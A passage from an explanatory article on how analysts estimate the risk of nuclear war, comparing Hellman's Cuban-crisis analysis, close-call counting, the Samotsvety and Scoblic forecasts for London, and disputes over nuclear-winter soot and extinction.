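4. The explosions set cities on fire.
5. Soot from the fires reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather.
6. The soot blocks sunlight, the Earth cools and crops fail.
7. Famine spreads to countries that took no part in the war.
8. Civilisation collapses permanently, or humanity dies out.

Historians can study many crises and false alarms. But the one nuclear war so far took place in 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, so they can learn little from it about how a war between two nuclear powers would begin or escalate.

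### Hellman's estimate from the Cuban missile crisis

In 2008, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman published what appears to be the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He considered only one route to full-scale war, a crisis over Cuba. Hellman (2012) explained the four steps of this analysis to students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

| Step | Hellman's value | Basis |
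|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years |
| The event leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
| The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Opinions of people involved in 1962 |
| The war becomes full-scale | 10% to 50% | Judgement |
| Full-scale war | 0.02% to 0.5% a year | Product of the four |

The three events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey that led to the 1962 crisis, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defence in Eastern Europe.

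The first two values come from the historical record, but they contain less information than they seem to, because the number of events cancels out. Three events in 50 years, multiplied by one crisis in three events, is one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year, and counting six events would have given the same result. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate of something that has happened once in 50 years runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Hellman thought 1% or 4% would also be defensible, but he used a single figure, so the 25-fold range in his final answer comes entirely from the last two steps.

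Hellman based his estimate of the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use on the judgments of people involved in the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his National Security Advisor, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. The advisers had also given little thought to the possibility that Soviet troops on the island had nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, and the troops did have them.

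Keeping Bundy's 1% would have lowered the bottom of the final range from 0.02% to 0.002%. Hellman has good reason to think Bundy was overconfident, but Kennedy didn't know about the torpedoes either, so their discovery is a reason to raise both men's estimates. It doesn't show whose estimate was closer to the truth.

In a later summary, Hellman called his range a lower bound because it leaves out every other cause of war. He compared the danger to living near at least 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. The range is a lower bound only if the four values he included aren't too high, and nobody can check the last two against a record.

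### How close did each incident come?

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover every important route to nuclear war. Their fault tree has 14 scenarios in two branches. In six of them, a state deliberately strikes first during a war or a crisis. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack and strikes back. The mistake might come from a terrorist bomb, an accident with a warhead, a military exercise, a faulty computer chip or a technician loading a training tape into a live system. For each branch, the model multiplies the yearly rate of such events by the chance that one of them leads to a nuclear strike, and adds the two results.

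The authors also collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but they declined to calculate a probability, which would have required judging how close each incident came to nuclear war. Experts disagree about that. In 2014, Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued that many incidents came quite close. In 2017, Bruno Tertrais argued that none had since 1945.

Analysts sometimes disagree about how close a past crisis came to nuclear war because witnesses' accounts conflict. During the Cuban crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. According to others, Arkhipov only helped to calm Savitsky down, and the submarine was never close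 to firing. An analyst would count the incident as a nuclear attack prevented by one man's refusal only if they believed the first version.

Additional records of the Cuban missile crisis have not settled the disagreement. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* says that declassified documents and eyewitness testimony revealed many moments at which the crisis might have escalated, but that people can argue over whether these were close calls that show how likely deterrence is to fail.

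A 2022 calculation shows that simply counting incidents doesn't help much. A reader commenting on an article by Scoblic and Rosenberg about nuclear risk applied Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of an event that has rarely or never happened. The rule adds one to the number of times the event has occurred and two to the number of opportunities, then divides the first by the second. With 16 close calls in 69 years, it gives a 24% chance of a close call each year. None of the 16 ended in a nuclear detonation, so it gives a chance of a little under 6% that the next one will. Multiplying the two gives about a 1.4% chance of a detonation each year.

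If the list had contained 60 close calls instead, the yearly chance of a close call would rise to 86%, but the chance that any one of them ends in a detonation would fall to 1.6%, because each extra close call is also another case that ended peacefully. The product would still be about 1.4%. This may be why some people are alarmed by the same history that others find reassuring.

The estimate changes only when an analyst judges how dangerous each incident was. If each of 60 incidents in 72 years had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the average risk was about 0.8% a year. An analyst who put each chance at 0.1% would get a risk ten times lower, about 0.08% a year.

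Analysts must also decide whether past incidents are still a good guide to the current risk. The reader who did the calculation thought a figure ten times lower was reasonable for a normal year, because early-warning systems have improved and officials have seen many false alarms. Another commenter worried about the political mood. In 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like an American missile, and President Yeltsin waited until it was clearly heading away. Russia's relations with the West were good at the time, and a leader who expected an attack might not have waited.

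In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (October 2022), Hellman compared the risk of nuclear war to Russian roulette. He thought the world had been pulling the trigger once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine and was now pulling it once a year. If the gun has six chambers, the risk rose from about 1% a year to 17%. Years without nuclear war are weak evidence against this estimate. Three in a row would have a 58% chance at Hellman's rate and a 98% chance if the risk were 0.8% a year.

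### Two estimates for London

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with strong records, five of them from the forecasting group Samotsvety, estimated the chance that a given person in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. Samotsvety (2022) reported a combined estimate of 24 in a million and did not recommend leaving the city.

Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist who had worked on the US Senate's approval of the New START arms treaty, thought this was far too low. He had doubts about putting numbers on nuclear war, but gave his own so that readers could see where he disagreed. The step values in the table come from Samotsvety and Scoblic, and the other figures are calculated from them.

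| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO fight a nuclear war (per year) | 0.8% | 1.25% | 1.6 | 16% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 | 47% |
| An informed resident doesn't get out in time | 25% | 70% | 2.8 | 37% |
| Share of people in central London who die | 78% | 78% | 1 | 0% |
| Risk of death in one month, per million | 23.5 | 370 | 16 | 100% |

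The two sides were fairly close on the chance of nuclear war, although they reached their estimates differently. Samotsvety started with the researcher Luisa Rodríguez's estimate of a 0.38% chance per year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. They thought this was too high for a normal year, because governments had learned from close calls and had better ways to calm a crisis. They then adjusted upwards for the invasion. Scoblic replied that the only example they linked to, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, dated from 1963, and that most arms control treaties between the two countries had since collapsed.

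Scoblic added a step to reach his own figure, giving a 5% chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. The extra step let him use some history for the first probability, since the two sides have often come close to direct fighting and have largely avoided it. He reached the 25% by combining his own judgement with an informal survey of nuclear experts, whose answers varied widely.

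Nearly half the gap comes from the next step, whether a nuclear war would reach London. Samotsvety expected leaders to have chances to stop at each stage, and expected Russia to hesitate to attack the capital of a country with its own nuclear weapons. Scoblic thought 18% was far too confident an answer to a question that strategists have argued about since the start of the Cold War. He quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said of its annual war exercise, "It ends bad." He also argued that London contains political and military leaders whom Russia might want to kill, and that each side has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons.

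Samotsvety answered that a hard question doesn't need an answer near 50%. A nuclear incident could remain a single accident, stay in Ukraine, stay in Europe or spread to places such as London. They argued that someone with no idea which would happen should give each a 25% chance, and that fear of retaliation should lower the last. Scoblic objected that the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. Splitting "stays in Ukraine" into one battlefield, one region and the whole country would lower the probability for London without any new evidence about Russia.

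Much of the disagreement about escape, by contrast, was about wording. Scoblic had imagined people trying to leave after nuclear war had broken out in Europe, while Samotsvety meant readers who had chosen warning signs in advance and would leave much earlier. Scoblic agreed that such people would have a better chance, but doubted that many would really stay away for months. If he had used 25% for this step, his total would have fallen to about 130 in a million.

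Scoblic and Samotsvety agreed completely only on the last step, which is also the only one for which they could use a physical model. Scoblic first thought Samotsvety meant a single small "tactical" weapon, which he expected to kill about 8% of people in central London. Using NukeMap, an online tool that estimates the effects of nuclear explosions, he found that it would take a one-megaton bomb to kill 78% immediately. After Samotsvety explained that their question covered larger attacks, he accepted their figure.

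This agreement made the totals differ more. With 8% for deaths, Scoblic's total would have been about 38 in a million, close to Samotsvety's 24, because the low figure would have offset his much higher figures for escalation and escape. The two sides might then have thought they agreed about the risk.

In their reply, two of the Samotsvety forecasters attributed the order-of-magnitude difference to the steps about escape and the baseline risk of war. Those steps don't fully explain it. If both sides had agreed on them, Scoblic's total would still be 3.6 times Samotsvety's because of the disagreement about London.

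The forecasters also disagreed much more than the comparison suggests. Their individual estimates ran from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest before combining the rest, which raised the group's figure from 3.1 to 24 in a million. In an update that October, Samotsvety (2022) guessed that a reader who stayed in London for the next one to three months would lose between 2 and 300 hours of life on average. They warned that each forecast had a large effect on the result because there were so few forecasts.

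### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending civilisation in countries that were not attacked. The main reason to fear something worse is nuclear winter. In the early 1980s, climate modellers found that smoke from burning cities might cause freezing temperatures in summer. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that larger studies later softened the most extreme predictions but still found that a war between the superpowers would cause catastrophic global cooling.

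Since 2007, researchers have also modelled smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. The climate scientists Alan Robock and Owen Toon and their colleagues estimated how much soot the burning cities would produce and started their climate simulations with that soot already high in the atmosphere. They found that even a regional war could cool the Earth enough to harm agriculture worldwide. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires as well. In their model, most of the soot stayed too low in the atmosphere to last long, so the climate changed much less.

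Height matters because rain and contact with the ground clear soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while soot in the stratosphere can remain for years. Ross reports that the studies largely agree that large amounts of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet substantially, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get there.

Like a total risk, the amount of soot in the stratosphere is a product of several factors: how much material there is to burn, how much of it burns, how much of that becomes soot, and how much of the soot rises high enough. Suppose two teams agree that half the material burns and that 2% of this becomes soot. One assumes 100 million tonnes of material and that 80% of the soot reaches the stratosphere, which gives 0.8 million tonnes. The other assumes 50 million tonnes and 8%, which gives 0.04 million. Their answers differ by a factor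 of 20, and about three quarters of the gap on a log scale comes from the share that rises. (These numbers are invented and don't represent either group.)

The factors aren't independent, though. A hotter fire pushes smoke higher, so a team that assumes less fuel will get both less soot and a weaker plume. Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that the area simulated by Reisner's group at Los Alamos contained much less to burn than a dense Indian or Pakistani city. The group defended its conclusion in a published reply. The disagreement about how smoke rises may therefore come partly from different assumptions about how much there is to burn in a city.

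The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, concluded that atmospheric models can predict how high a plume will rise if they have accurate information about the fire, but the models that supply this information are often inadequate, especially for cities. Scientists know much more about the fuel in forests than in urban areas, and historical city fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed. Scientists also don't know how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much soot rain would remove. According to the committee, different reasonable assumptions about the smoke can lead to vastly different predicted outcomes for the same war.

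Simulation has narrowed disagreement about the climate more than about fires. Climate modellers can test their work against decades of observations and, to some extent, large volcanic eruptions. Nobody has measured the smoke from a modern city after a nuclear attack, so a more detailed fire model can give a precise but wrong answer.

The committee did no modelling of its own and largely avoided choosing between the existing studies, but it did moderate some assumptions about the war. Some earlier studies had assumed that countries would use all their nuclear weapons, but the committee considered about half more plausible. It also expected most targets to lie outside cities, where there would be less to burn. It proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads.

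Ross offers a political explanation for the dispute. University scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. If nuclear winter is real, a country could ruin itself by attacking even if its enemy never fired back, which weakens the case for weapons suited to a first strike. He argues that the laboratories have an interest in rejecting this conclusion, though he accepts that criticism of the university scientists' work sometimes has a basis.

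The pattern is a reason not to treat several studies from one side as independent confirmation. It can't show how high the soot would rise. University scientists who oppose nuclear weapons may also be biased.

A better test would be to give every team the same inputs. The National Academies recommended a series of such comparisons, one for each part of the pathway, as climate scientists do for global warming. If two models gave different results for the same fire, the teams would know they disagreed about the smoke, but if the results matched, the earlier gap must have come from each team's assumptions about the city. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study of the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

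### From failed harvests to extinction

Even if researchers agreed about the cooling, the later steps would still be uncertain. The National Academies expect widespread cooling and reduced rainfall to cut harvests, with major effects on temperate regions north of 30 degrees latitude. But most research on crops and ecosystems has examined gradual warming over a century rather than the sudden cooling a nuclear war would cause. In some dry regions, plants might grow better because less water would evaporate.

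How many people starved would also depend on what the survivors did. Governments might share food or stop exporting it, farmers might be unable to get fuel and fertiliser, and refugees might overwhelm the places they reached. The committee found that the parts of the pathway that depend on human decisions are among the most uncertain, although policymakers most need answers there. It didn't estimate the chance of extinction, and its study left out radioactive fallout, which could also kill people far from the targets.

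Published estimates for the end of the pathway rest almost entirely on judgement. In 2021, Michael Aird extrapolated a median of 1.58% for nuclear war's contribution to existential risk by 2100. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave estimates of nuclear extinction within the range of earlier forecasts, but those forecasts were about slightly different outcomes. This overlap is also weak confirmation because none of the earlier forecasters had seen a comparable case.

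Someone who accepts a total like Aird's 1.58% could also hold almost any view about the last steps, from thinking humanity would almost certainly recover from a nuclear war to thinking it almost certainly wouldn't. At the bottom of Hellman's range, 0.02% a year, the chance of a full-scale war between 2021 and 2100 is about 1.6%, so nearly every such war would have to be an existential catastrophe to produce Aird's figure. At the top, 0.5% a year, the chance of war is about 33%, and only one war in twenty would have to be an existential catastrophe.

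Better research on soot could change estimates of the overall risk without settling whether humanity would survive a nuclear winter. If very little soot would reach the stratosphere, worldwide famine from nuclear winter becomes unlikely, and people on both sides of that question should lower their estimates. If a lot of soot would get there, they would still disagree about whether the survivors could feed themselves and rebuild.
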